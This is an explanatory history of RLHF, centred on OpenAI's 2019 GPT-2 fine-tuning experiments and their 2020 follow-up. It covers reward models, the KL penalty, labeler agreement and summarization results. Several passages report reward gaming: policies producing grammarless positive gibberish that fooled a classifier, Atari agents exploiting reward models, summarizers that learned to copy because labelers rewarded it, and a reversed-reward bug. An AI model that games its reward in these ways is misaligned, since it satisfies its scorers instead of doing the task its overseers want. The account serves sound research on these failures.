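The experiments on GPT-2 used two kinds of task. In one, the model continued an excerpt from a book, and people chose the most positive and happy continuation or, in a separate experiment, the most vividly descriptive one. In the other, the model summarized news articles or Reddit posts. OpenAI treated both tasks as completing a text, so to get a summary, it gave the model the article or post followed by "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read"), which Reddit users write before their own summaries.

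The basic loop of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning survived from 2017, but Ziegler and colleagues changed many of the parts inside it.

| Part | Atari and robots, 2017 | GPT-2, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | two clips of 1–2 seconds | four continuations of the same text |
| Possible answers | left, right, tie, can't tell | the best of the four |
| Allowance for random answers | 10 percent | none |
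| Reward model | average of three small networks with random starting weights | one copy of GPT-2 (774 million parameters) with a new final layer |
| What the reward model scores | every step | the finished text, once |
| Normalized rewards | yes | yes |
| Choice of questions | clips on which the three networks disagree | no selection by disagreement |
| Policy at the start | random | GPT-2 |
| Learning algorithm | A2C or TRPO | PPO |
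| Penalty for leaving the starting policy | none | KL penalty |
| New labels during training | yes | yes for the main summary models, both ways for style |
| True reward to check against | game score or robot reward | only in a test with artificial labels |

### Four continuations instead of two clips

A contractor could compare two Atari clips in a few seconds, but a labeler in the 2019 experiments had to read a Reddit post, which could be 500 tokens long, before judging any summary of it. Showing the labeler four summaries instead of two produced more information for each post read, because choosing the best of four ranks it above each of the other three.

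The reward model then has to predict a choice among four. If x is the prompt, y₀ to y₃ are the continuations and b is the number of the one the person chose, the loss for one question is

loss = −ln [exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ))].

The published formula lacks the minus sign, so minimizing it as printed would train the reward model to give the chosen text the lowest score. With only two options, the fraction is the Bradley–Terry formula from the Atari work.

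Suppose the reward model gives the four continuations scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1. The exponentials are 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 5.09, so the first continuation has a predicted probability of 0.53. The loss is 0.63 if the person picks that one, 1.63 if she picks either of the middle two, and 2.63 if she picks the last. A reward model that scores all four the same has a loss of 1.39 whichever she picks.

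This formula does not allow for careless clicks, so a single wrong answer on an obvious question can cause a very large loss. Ziegler and colleagues do not explain the omission. Slips may have mattered less than honest disagreement, because the four texts usually came from the same policy and were often close in quality. When two of the researchers answered the same questions, they agreed only about 60 percent of the time. The formula already predicts near-random answers when scores are close.

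The team had first asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10, which can carry more information than a choice. Good labelers often used the scale differently from one another, so the team had to adjust their ratings before combining them. Many ratings fell on one or two values, such as 7 and 8, so a careless labeler could pass the quality checks by always giving a typical number. Labelers also shifted their standards during training as the policy's writing changed.

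Researchers in machine translation had found ratings more useful than comparisons. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked 16 students to rate 800 machine translations on a five-point scale and another 14 to compare the same translations in pairs. Agreement between students was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Correcting for each student's habit of using one part of the rating scale raised agreement on ratings to 0.28. A reward model trained on the corrected ratings tracked translation quality better than one trained on the comparisons.

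The two findings are compatible. Kreutzer's students judged a fixed set of translations in shuffled order, so one correction per student was enough. If a labeler's standards shift as the policy improves, their ratings would need a correction that changes over time. Having labelers choose among four texts avoids the need for any correction.

Ziegler and colleagues sent 5 percent of their questions to five different labelers and reported the agreement, which was low. Two labelers picked the same text 38 percent of the time for positive sentiment and 46 percent of the time for Reddit summaries, compared with 25 percent by chance. This low agreement is a better criticism than the one in a 2020 paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, which unfairly objects that nobody had evaluated how reliable the comparisons were in the experiments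 on summaries and language models.

### A reward model built from GPT-2

The reward models of 2017 were tiny by later standards. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues used a network with four convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in an image, and one layer of 64 units. It had a few hundred thousand parameters at most. Its weights started out random, and a few thousand labels were enough to teach it roughly which events on the screen were good.

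Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model from GPT-2, replacing the output layer, which predicts the next token, with a new random layer that produces a single number. A network that started from random weights would have had to learn English from the same labels that were supposed to teach it what people prefer. Radford had found in 2017 that a model trained only to predict text could learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples, which suggested that pretraining provides much of what a reward model needs.

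The 2019 method seems to have dropped the ensemble of three reward models. The paper describes only one, and it mentions choosing the most informative questions as something to try later. It gives no reason for the change, but two seem plausible. Choosing clips by disagreement between the models had hurt performance on some tasks in 2017, and the 2018 Atari follow-up had already stopped doing it. An ensemble would also have meant training three copies of a 774-million-parameter network, each thousands of times larger than the reward models used for Atari.

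Ziegler and colleagues kept normalization because scores learned from choices have no fixed zero. They shifted and rescaled the scores so that those for the original model's text had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the raw scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 4, for instance, the program multiplies each by 0.25 and subtracts 0.5. A rescaled score of 2 always means two standard deviations better than the original model's average, even after the team retrains the reward model.

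The policy and the reward model both started from GPT-2, so the team tried to combine them into one network with two outputs. This would have saved computation, because one pass could serve both. The researchers also hoped that training on text generation would improve the reward model's evaluations and keep it strong enough that the policy could not exploit it.

Several attempts to use one shared network for both the policy and the reward model failed. The policy trained on 2 million samples and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels, about one for every 33 samples. To keep the shared network good at both jobs, the team would have had to go through the labels many times, and the reward model would have started memorizing them. With separate networks, one pass through the labels was enough. The team therefore kept the networks separate because of these failures as well as the precedent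 from Atari.

### One score for a finished text

On Atari, the reward model had to divide each human judgment among the 25 steps of a clip, on the assumption that people add up what happens in it. With text, the labeler reads the whole continuation and the reward model scores it as a whole, so the method no longer needs that assumption. A person can prefer a summary because its last sentence makes sense of the first, and the model doesn't have to assign the reward for that to individual words.

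In OpenAI's released program, the reward model produces a score after every token. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of that program, the training code uses only the last score, which is based on the prompt and the full continuation. The code also does not discount rewards, so this final score counts in full for the first token.

The learning algorithm still has to determine which tokens contributed to a good score. The policy network has a second output that estimates, from the text so far, how much reward is still to come. If a token leads to more reward than this estimate predicted, training makes that token more likely. A2C had used the same technique on Atari.

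Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, replaced A2C and TRPO. Ziegler and colleagues do not say why they chose it, though OpenAI's code library already included it. Like TRPO, PPO keeps the policy from changing too much at once, but its calculation is simpler. It divides each token's new probability by the probability the token had when the policy wrote the text, and removes the incentive to push this ratio more than 20 percent away from 1. This lets the algorithm safely reuse each batch of text, and the team made four passes over every batch.

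Training on two million continuations of 24 tokens involved 48 million token choices, about as many as the 50 million steps in an Atari run. But an Atari game could continue for thousands of steps after a mistake, whereas a continuation ended after 24 tokens and a summary after 75.

A text that stops after exactly 24 tokens usually breaks off mid-sentence, so for the style tasks the team cut each continuation at the first period between tokens 16 and 24. If there was no period in that range, the text received a score of −1 instead of the reward model's score. People saw only continuations that passed this test. The fixed score was a small hand-written reward inside a method meant to replace hand-written rewards, much like the penalty that the 2017 team used instead of ending an episode when a robot fell over.

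### The penalty for drifting from the pretrained model

The largest addition was the KL penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues took over from earlier work on music and dialogue. If π is the policy and ρ is the model it started as, the reward for writing continuation y after prompt x becomes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the penalty is β times the KL divergence of π from ρ. For any given prompt, one policy earns the highest average reward:

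π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The penalized reward of any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. Training with the penalty therefore amounts to approximating a reweighted version of the original model, in which good continuations become more common and bad ones rarer.

Suppose the original model writes continuation A with probability 0.9 and continuation B with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. With β = 1, the weights are 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 × e¹ = 0.27, so the best policy writes B 23 percent of the time. With β = 0.5 it writes B 45 percent of the time, and with β = 0.1 it almost always writes B.

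If the example also includes a string of nonsense that the original model would write once in a trillion attempts, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a 3, the best policy with β = 0.1 writes it less than 1 percent of the time. With β = 0.05, the best policy writes almost nothing else. A moderate penalty can limit the effect of a large error in the reward model if the original model is unlikely enough to write the text, but this protection can disappear quite suddenly as the penalty gets weaker.

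The program applies the penalty to each token but adds the reward model's score only at the last one. In an example from Hugging Face, one update changes the log probabilities of three tokens by −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. If the reward model scores the text at 0.4 and the penalty coefficient β is 0.15, the first two tokens receive rewards of 0.05 and 0.01 because they have become less likely than under the original model. The third receives 0.4 minus a penalty of 0.10.

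For the summaries, the team fixed β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the style tasks judged by people, it chose a target divergence and let the program adjust β, because runs with the same β but different random seeds had sometimes ended up at very different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. The program raised β, by up to 2 percent per adjustment, if the policy had drifted too far and lowered it if the policy had drifted too little. The target for positive sentiment was 10 nats, the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural. At that distance, a typical 24-token continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the original model, a factor of about 1.5 per token.

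Atari agents had no such penalty and little need for one. An untrained policy presses buttons at random, so it has no behavior worth preserving. The game program also draws every screen, so an agent can reach strange states in Pong, as some did, but it can't produce a screen that the game would never draw. A language model writes everything the reward model scores except the prompt. No program rules out nonsense, so the penalty helps to prevent it.

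Ziegler and colleagues give two further purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy's writing varied, because a policy that always produced the same text would be very far from the original model. The Atari and robot agents received a bonus for random behavior (an entropy bonus), which had a similar effect. The penalty also helps define the style tasks. The researchers asked labelers to judge only how happy or descriptive a continuation was, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic by holding the policy close to the pretrained model.

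### Labels during training

The team kept the principle from Atari that people should judge what the policy is doing now. It fixed in advance how many labels it wanted by each point in training. If N₀ is the number of labels at the start, N the number at the end and n the number of texts the policy has written so far, the target is

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) [1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²].

For example, a schedule that starts with 10,000 labels and ends with 60,000 requires about 31,900 a quarter of the way through and 47,500 at the halfway point. Labels arrive fastest early on, as they did in 2017. If the labelers fell behind, policy training paused. The system also kept at least 1,000 questions waiting so that the labelers, who worked through the company Scale AI, would not run out. A label typically came back about half an hour after the policy wrote the text.

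Christiano and colleagues had updated their reward model continuously and kept only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would have enough influence. Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs once before policy training began and then retrained it 19 times, at equal intervals in the number of labels collected. Each time, they started with a fresh copy of the original language model, added a new final layer, and trained it on all the labels collected so far. Starting again meant that no reward model was trained on the same label twice, and it was practical because even 60,000 labels are a small dataset for a network of this size.

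Setting N equal to N₀ turns the same schedule into offline data collection. The team also ran this version, although offline collection had failed on Pong. GPT-2 can already write sentences at the start, so it gives labelers a much better range of behavior to judge than a Pong agent that misses the ball.

### Checking results without a game score

Text has no game score, so Ziegler and colleagues built an artificial version of the sentiment task. They trained a small network to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and treated its output as the true reward. In place of a human labeler, a program always chose the continuation that this network rated most positive. The policy was a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

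With 20,000 to 60,000 artificial labels, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the network's output. Early in training, the learned reward sometimes led to faster progress, as it had on some of the robot tasks in 2017.

The known reward also let the researchers compare their trained policies with the best possible policy at each distance from the original model, which they could not do in Atari. The formula for π* gives this best policy, and they could estimate its score by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them. After 2 million continuations, the trained policies scored clearly below this optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate works only for small distances, because the original model almost never produces the texts that matter at large ones.

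They also removed the penalty. The policy then produced strings of cheerful words with no grammar, such as "easily easily easily", after every prompt. An entropy bonus made the strings more varied but no more sensible. The sentiment network rated both kinds of gibberish as 99.97 percent likely to be positive.

That rating shows how limited the artificial task was as a replacement. An Atari score measures something real about the game, even if an agent can sometimes exploit it, but the sentiment network was only a stand-in for what people mean by positive writing, and it was badly wrong about text unlike any Amazon review. The experiment could test whether the method optimized a given target efficiently, but not whether human labels would provide the right target. Because its labeler was perfectly consistent, it also couldn't measure the effect of disagreement between people.

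For the real tasks, the team had to ask people again. During training, some questions showed labelers two texts from the original model and two from the current policy, and the team used the answers to keep a running estimate of how often the policy won. The labelers who judged the final comparisons came from the same pool that had produced the training data. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous", because a policy can score well with those labelers by exploiting quirks in how they work. They published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

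### What language researchers had already tried

Several parts of the 2019 method have no counterpart in the Atari work because they address problems that language researchers had encountered independently. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues used automatic overlap scores as rewards. They started from a network that could already predict words and combined the reward with the ordinary word-prediction objective, so that the network moved away from its starting point slowly. This gave better results than word prediction alone on summaries, translations and image captions.

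Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained one summarizer without such an anchor, purely on ROUGE, and another on a mixture of ROUGE and word prediction. People then rated the models' summaries of 100 news articles. The ROUGE-only model had the highest scores on two versions of ROUGE, but its summaries were rated the least readable of all the models tested. Summaries from the model trained on the mixture were rated the most readable and relevant.

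Mixing the two objectives serves much the same purpose as a KL penalty, but it needs a good human-written text for every prompt. The penalty needs only the original model's probabilities, so it suits tasks like "continue this story happily" better, since nobody has a collection of correct answers for them.

Human feedback had been used on text before OpenAI's paper. Customers of an online marketplace had given 148,000 star ratings to translated product titles, but training on them gave disappointing results. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that the ratings were unreliable, so they studied reliability closely. Their own 800 carefully collected ratings were enough to train a reward model that improved a translation system by more than one BLEU point. All of the ratings came from before training, so none were of the improved system's output.

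In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues computed rewards from how people responded to chatbots instead of asking them for judgments. They put more than 40 chatbots online and measured how positive people's replies were, how much they typed and how often they wrote "ha", among other signals. A chatbot trained without a KL penalty learned to ask a question every turn and to fill every reply to the maximum length with garbled text. The best version with the penalty received a total of 14.7 on five seven-point ratings, compared with 11.9 for the one without. But its quality ratings were no better than those of the model it had started from, which the researchers blamed on their choice of rewards.

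Jaques and colleagues argued that asking people to press a button, as Christiano's team had done, does not scale. Their users could vote on the chatbot's individual replies but rarely did, and a chatbot trained on the votes did worse than one trained on the sentiment of users' responses. This is good evidence against relying on volunteers to vote during a conversation, but weaker evidence against OpenAI's approach, in which paid labelers answered every question they were shown.

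The closest parallel to OpenAI's paper appeared in the same month. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, also learned a reward for summaries from human judgments and trained summarizers on it. They used an existing set of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, each rated by five crowd workers. Across individual summaries, versions of ROUGE correlated at less than 0.3 with these ratings. More than half of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE were not good according to the workers' ratings.

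Their best reward model was a small trainable network on top of BERT, a pretrained language model from Google that they left unchanged because they had so little data. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.51 when they turned the ratings into pairs and trained it to predict which summary in each pair was better, and 0.49 when they trained it on the ratings directly. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of Kreutzer's result on translations.

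Böhm and colleagues then took a summarizer trained on ROUGE and retrained it on the learned reward. Its ROUGE scores fell slightly. Three readers compared the two versions on 20 articles, and rated the new one higher on 75 percent of them and the old one higher on 15 percent. Twenty articles are too few for the exact figures to be reliable, but the preference for the new version agrees with what Paulus and his co-authors had found about ROUGE.

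The two teams differed most in how much of the system they exposed to human judgment. Böhm and colleagues had ratings only of other systems' summaries, and they used the learned reward to train only the part of their summarizer that selects sentences. A separate part rephrased those sentences and made mistakes that the reward could not correct. For example, one article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, arrived late for a workout, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. Ziegler and colleagues trained their whole model on the reward, so a labeler who noticed such an error could, at least in principle, teach the model to avoid it.

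## 2019: What the experiments on GPT-2 found

OpenAI published its results on 19 September 2019. The models learned to write what the labelers preferred, which on the two style tasks was roughly what the researchers wanted. For summaries, the labelers preferred sentences copied from the source, so the models learned to copy.

In the artificial sentiment task, a classifier provided the labels instead of people, so the labels were perfectly consistent, and the training worked. The other experiments then tested the training with labels from people.

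### Happy and descriptive writing

Both style tasks started from a GPT-2 with some extra training on books. For happy continuations, the instructions asked labelers to consider the moods of the characters, the narrator and the events. For descriptive ones, labelers had to count only physical details, such as how a scene looks, sounds or smells. Labelers also learned from about 50 questions that the researchers had answered.

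Ziegler and colleagues compared the results on 1,024 new book excerpts, with three labelers judging each comparison. After training on only 5,000 answers, the model beat its original version on 88 percent of excerpts for happiness and 86 percent for description.

Seven of the nine happy continuations in the paper's appendix contain a smile, compared with none of the nine from the original model. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to a senior constable at a police station. The original model continued with lines such as "Hello, can I help you?", while in all three published continuations from the trained model, the officer smiles at them. Adding a smile is an easy way to make a 24-token continuation happier, but it is a narrow idea of happiness. The labelers could not easily correct this, because they compared four continuations of one excerpt at a time and couldn't see that the model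 did the same thing with other excerpts.

More labels brought little improvement. A model trained on 20,000 labels beat the one trained on 5,000 on only 52 percent of excerpts for happiness and 53 percent for description. Collecting labels online made almost no difference either. With the same number of labels, the online and offline models tied on happiness, and the online model won 52 percent of the time on description. Offline labels had failed on Pong, but GPT-2's first samples already included cheerful sentences for labelers to choose.

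Human labels also worked better than the classifier. In 77 percent of cases, labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human answers to the one trained on the classifier's score. The classifier had learned from Amazon reviews, and the model trained on it sometimes wrote like a reviewer. In the middle of an adventure story, a character says, "I love this. I love this whole room." The human-trained model had an advantage because its judges came from the same pool as the labelers whose answers trained it. Still, the result supports using human feedback over automatic scores.

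### What the summarizers learned

The summarization models trained on up to 60,000 labels, twelve times as many as the style models needed. The main model, here called the feedback model, started from GPT-2 and was not trained on human-written summaries. A supervised model learned to imitate the human-written summaries in each dataset, and a combined model did the same before training on 60,000 labels. The team also included lead-3, a simple method that copies the first three sentences of the text.

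Three labelers judged each of 1,024 Reddit posts and 1,024 news articles, using the same instructions as in training. The table gives the share of cases in which at least two of them preferred the feedback model.

| Feedback model compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Combined model | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
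| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

A model with 774 million parameters had apparently beaten human writers by a wide margin but lost to a rule that copies three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues found the win over human writers worrying, and the next table helps explain it. Each cell gives the number for Reddit first, then the number for news. The researchers checked accuracy themselves on 30 texts from each dataset.

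| Source of summary | Average ROUGE | Sentences copied whole | Accurate summaries out of 30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original GPT-2 | 10.6 / 20.6 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 |
| Feedback model | 11.2 / 28.7 | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 |
| Supervised model | 11.9 / 31.1 | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 |
| Combined model | 12.5 / 31.6 | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 |
| Lead-3 | 11.8 / 31.6 | all | not tested |
| People | not applicable | 1% / 3% | not tested |

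When summarizing news, the feedback model copied nearly all of its text, although nothing in its design encouraged copying. ROUGE scores ranked the models quite differently from the labelers. By ROUGE, the combined model scored highest, and the feedback model scored below the supervised one, which had learned from far more than 60,000 human-written summaries.

Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because they chose what to copy. The feedback model began its summary with the first three words of the source for 28 percent of Reddit posts and 78 percent of news articles. The figure fell to 0.2 percent when a post opened with a greeting or filler word such as "hey" or "okay", and to 1.4 percent when a news article opened with a label such as "Winner:". However, the original GPT-2 almost never copied these openings either, so the feedback model may have kept that habit and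 learned only that copying was rewarded. The researchers acknowledged that they could not show the reward model had learned anything subtler.

Copying did make the summaries more truthful. The supervised and combined models paraphrased, often badly. For example, one article about the boxers Floyd Mayweather and Manny Pacquiao described Mayweather as famous for his extravagant lifestyle and Pacquiao as 36 years old. The combined model merged them into a single "36-year-old boxer" renowned for his extravagant lifestyle.

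A copied sentence can mislead without its context. One Reddit post about an election recount gives a hypothetical example, introduced by "E.g.", in which a voting machine shows 120 votes but officials report 100. The feedback model copied the example without the "E.g.", so the made-up numbers in its summary read as fact. A labeler checking whether each sentence appears in the post would miss this error.

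### Why labelers preferred copied sentences

The labeling instructions partly explain the copying. Labelers were told that a summary is bad if it includes information missing from the text and, for news, that quotations must appear word for word, but they were told nothing about copying. The original GPT-2's summaries were accurate only 20 percent of the time, but the sentences it happened to copy were usually true, so labelers who followed the instructions would have rewarded copying from the start.

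This doesn't explain why the labelers also preferred copied text to human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. In its announcement, OpenAI suggested that the labelers wanted to work quickly and had found a shortcut in selecting any summary that copied.

Labelers would have saved a lot of time by checking only whether a summary's sentences appeared in the post, which takes a few seconds. A Reddit post of the maximum length and four full-length summaries come to about 600 words, which take two or three minutes to read. If every post were that long, reading everything for 60,000 labels would take more than 2,000 hours. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues could judge a pair of clips in seconds, so a shortcut would have saved them much less time.

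Some of the human-written summaries were also poor. Reddit users summarize their own posts, often as a joke. For a long, heartfelt post about a musician, the human summary was "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The feedback model copied four sentences from the post about how much the music moves the writer, and a labeler could reasonably prefer those.

The news summaries had a different problem, which was weak coherence. The dataset's creators had used the bullet points that CNN and the *Daily Mail* published alongside their articles as summaries. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had such summaries rated by crowd workers who knew nothing of OpenAI's labelers. The bullet points averaged 3.2 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 3.9 for summaries by Pegasus, a model trained to imitate them. One set of bullet points about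 an expensive handbag doesn't mention its maker, Hermes, until the last sentence, and doesn't connect the name to the bag.

Stiennon and colleagues later found that carefully trained labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its bullet points. The researchers examined the strongest of these preferences and thought they were reasonable, because many bullet points left out a key point or added facts that weren't in the article. But such labelers rated simple copying poorly on Reddit posts, although the team had by then removed posts with very short or very long summaries.

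OpenAI's 2019 explanation therefore seems too critical of the people who judged the news summaries. They may have taken shortcuts, but careful readers would often have made the same choices. The explanation is more convincing for the Reddit summaries, where better-trained labelers did not share the preference for copying.

### How often researchers and labelers agreed

The team measured agreement as the chance that two people picked the same text out of four. It used 100 questions from each of two tasks, all about text from the original GPT-2. Five labelers had already answered every question, and two researchers then answered them.

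| Who answered | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

(The main text of the paper gives 38 and 46 percent as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but the detailed results in the appendix show that these are the figures for pairs of labelers.)

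On happy continuations, the labelers seem to have judged as the researchers did, but less carefully. A labeler who answered as a researcher would about half the time and clicked at random otherwise would agree with researchers 44 percent of the time, as observed. Two such labelers would agree with each other about 35 percent of the time, close to the actual 38 percent. Random errors like these are fairly harmless because they tend to cancel out over thousands of labels.

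The same calculation doesn't fit the data for Reddit summaries. Labelers agreed with researchers only 38 percent of the time. If random clicking were the cause, they would have clicked at random on nearly two-thirds of the questions, and two labelers would have agreed with each other about 30 percent of the time. They actually agreed 46 percent of the time. The labelers seem to have shared a standard that the researchers didn't, and a reward model trained on more of their answers would only learn that standard more precisely.

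These figures can't show that the shared standard was copying. The original GPT-2 rarely copied whole sentences, so most of the 100 questions would have included no obvious copy to choose. The sample is also small, and the figures that involve researchers have a margin of error of about five points. But that margin doesn't easily explain the gap between 30 and 46 percent.

### Why OpenAI chose summaries

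Irving told Filan in 2022 that the team chose summarization because it seemed to be a closed task. A summary depends only on the article, so a labeler has everything needed to judge it on one screen. Judging an answer to a general question may require consulting other sources.

He had since learned that the task isn't closed. A good summary might explain an article's jargon, and the explanation has to come from outside the article. He also mentioned a dataset in which many of the human-written summaries converted amounts of money into another currency, using exchange rates the writers had looked up.

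The 2019 instructions in effect made the task closed by ruling out information from outside the text being summarized. This made summaries easier to check, but a labeler who followed the rule strictly would have to mark down a helpful definition but not a copied sentence full of jargon. Irving later worked at DeepMind on GopherCite, a system that answers questions and supports its answers with quotations. He worked on it partly to study safety in a setting where people could ask anything and the model could look up what it needed.

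### What a game score would have caught

The style results suggest that the method itself still worked when it moved from control tasks to language. A pretrained model learned a vague goal from 5,000 human choices, slightly fewer than the 5,500 used for each Atari game. Training also worked with offline labels, which had failed in Pong. Pretraining made learning easier than it had been on Atari, at least when the goal was something GPT-2 could already do.

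The summarization experiments revealed a problem with the labelers' preferences themselves, which the control tasks had mostly hidden. When Atari agents exploited a frozen reward model, the model was predicting people's judgments incorrectly, and new labels could correct it. The summarization reward model probably predicted its labelers' judgments correctly, so more labels from the same people would have reinforced the copying. The result also looked excellent by the usual measure of success, which is how often labelers prefer the new model.

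Atari contractors had also taught some wrong lessons, such as hitting the ball in Pong instead of scoring, but the researchers could see the damage in the game score. For summaries, the only number they had was ROUGE, which people already distrusted, and the combined model scored higher on it even though labelers liked that model less. Ziegler and colleagues discovered the mismatch when they read the summaries themselves and disagreed with the labelers. They could do this because a Reddit post is short and easy to understand. On the harder tasks that OpenAI hoped to reach, the researchers might be no better than the labelers at telling a good answer from a bad one.

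Other safety researchers recognized that the results were mixed. Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new work in the field, especially liked the use of human evaluation, which he thought was much more robust than any automated measure. His view is fair for the style tasks, where human judgment exposed the weakness of the review classifier. But the summaries show that the reliability of human evaluation also depends on who the judges are and whether they helped train the model.

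### The trouble with labels on demand

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of their data for the poor summaries, and thought that collecting it online had made the problem worse. The half-hour turnaround left little time to check labels.

Scale AI normally tested its labelers with hidden benchmark questions. A few trusted labelers first answered many questions about the original GPT-2's text, and the questions on which several of them agreed became the benchmark. Scale then mixed these with real questions and removed freelancers who did badly on the benchmark. As training changed the policy's writing, the real questions stopped looking like the tests, so a labeler could in principle answer the tests carefully and rush the rest. By the time Scale spotted a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. Even with faster checking, if the trusted labelers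 all used the same shortcut, other labelers could do well on the benchmark by using it too.

The online system was also hard to build and debug. Because its parts ran together, a fault in any of them could ruin the whole run, and the researchers often had to switch back to offline training to find it. In one overnight run, a bug reversed the reward but kept the text fluent. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

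How much online collection helped is less certain. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the online model to the offline one 64 percent of the time according to the paper's detailed results, though its introduction gives 71 percent. On news, they preferred it 65 percent of the time. The researchers also found the offline model's Reddit summaries often inaccurate, and concluded that online collection was necessary for the best summaries. But each result came from a single training run, and runs varied a lot. On Reddit, for example, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 15,000 by 79 to 21 percent but lost to one trained on 30,000 by 60 to 40. Labelers also liked copied text, which might partly explain the online model's advantage.

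Ziegler and colleagues also thought they had asked labelers the wrong kind of question. A labeler might have to choose between a summary that is accurate but misses the point, one that makes the point clumsily and one that repeats itself. Honest people will weigh these faults differently, and their disagreement makes it hard to tell who is careless. For the same reason, the researchers were uneasy about relying on their own judgments, and the only ones they reported as results were their counts of accurate summaries.

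"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggests asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to propose a correction. Two people may disagree about which problem is worst but still agree that both are real. Labelers could also express more in a written criticism than by choosing one of four texts.

The team planned to collect labels in batches for its next experiments. It would gather a large set of labels on text from the original model, train the reward model on them, and keep that model fixed while training the policy. Then it would collect labels on the new policy's text and repeat. The Atari experiments had shown that agents can exploit a fixed reward model, but labelers could mark down such exploits in the next batch. Checkers could also spend days on each batch instead of minutes. The 2019 experiments did not test whether slower checking would help, because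 the team had expected online collection to be crucial and had used the same fast system even for its offline labels.

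## 2020–2026: What later systems kept and what they dropped

Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in batches, as the team had planned, and published the results in September 2020. By the counts in their appendix, about 23 percent of the roughly 65,000 comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. People were still judging the policy's writing, but no longer within half an hour of the policy producing it.

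### Closely managed labelers

The slower pace gave the researchers time to manage the labelers themselves. They hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling services, including Scale AI, and paid them by the hour, so a labeler earned nothing extra by rushing. In paid training, new labelers learned which summaries the researchers had chosen and why. On the job, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. This made it harder to pick any summary that copied text, a shortcut OpenAI had suspected labelers of taking in 2019. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room or at office hours, and the team fired those who did worst.

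Raw agreement rates from 2019 and 2020 are hard to compare because labelers chose among four texts in 2019 and between two in 2020. The table rescales the rates so that 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Reddit summaries | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parameters in the policy | 774 million | 1.3 or 6.7 billion |
| Main policy started from | GPT-2 | a model trained on human-written summaries |
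| Agreement between a labeler and a researcher | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Agreement between two researchers | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Preferred to human-written summaries | 96% | 61% (smaller model), about 70% (larger) |

The labelers' agreement with the researchers had tripled. The task had probably not become easier, since the researchers agreed with one another about as much as before. Cleaning the data afterwards could not replace training the labelers. When the team left out the labels that labelers were less sure of, the reward model became less accurate, and leaving out the weaker labelers did not help either.

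The heavy copying also disappeared. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's word pairs that also appeared, in the same order, in the post. It was 46 percent for the larger feedback model, 49 percent for a supervised model of the same size and 61 percent for the pretrained one. Labelers still slightly preferred copied text. Given two summaries by the small supervised model, they chose the one with more copying 58 percent of the time, and the researchers did so 62 percent of the time.

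Because the team changed so much at once, it is hard to know what stopped the copying. Starting from a model already trained on human-written summaries may explain much of it. The combined model from 2019 also started that way, and only 6 percent of the sentences in its Reddit summaries were copied whole, even with the old labelers.

The lower win rate over human-written summaries is better evidence than the 96 percent of 2019, because the judges were more careful and the human-written summaries were better. The team had kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which removed many of the worst summaries. A supervised model ten times the size of the smaller feedback model won only 43 percent of the time. Some of the gain came from writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowers the larger feedback model's win rate to about 65 percent.

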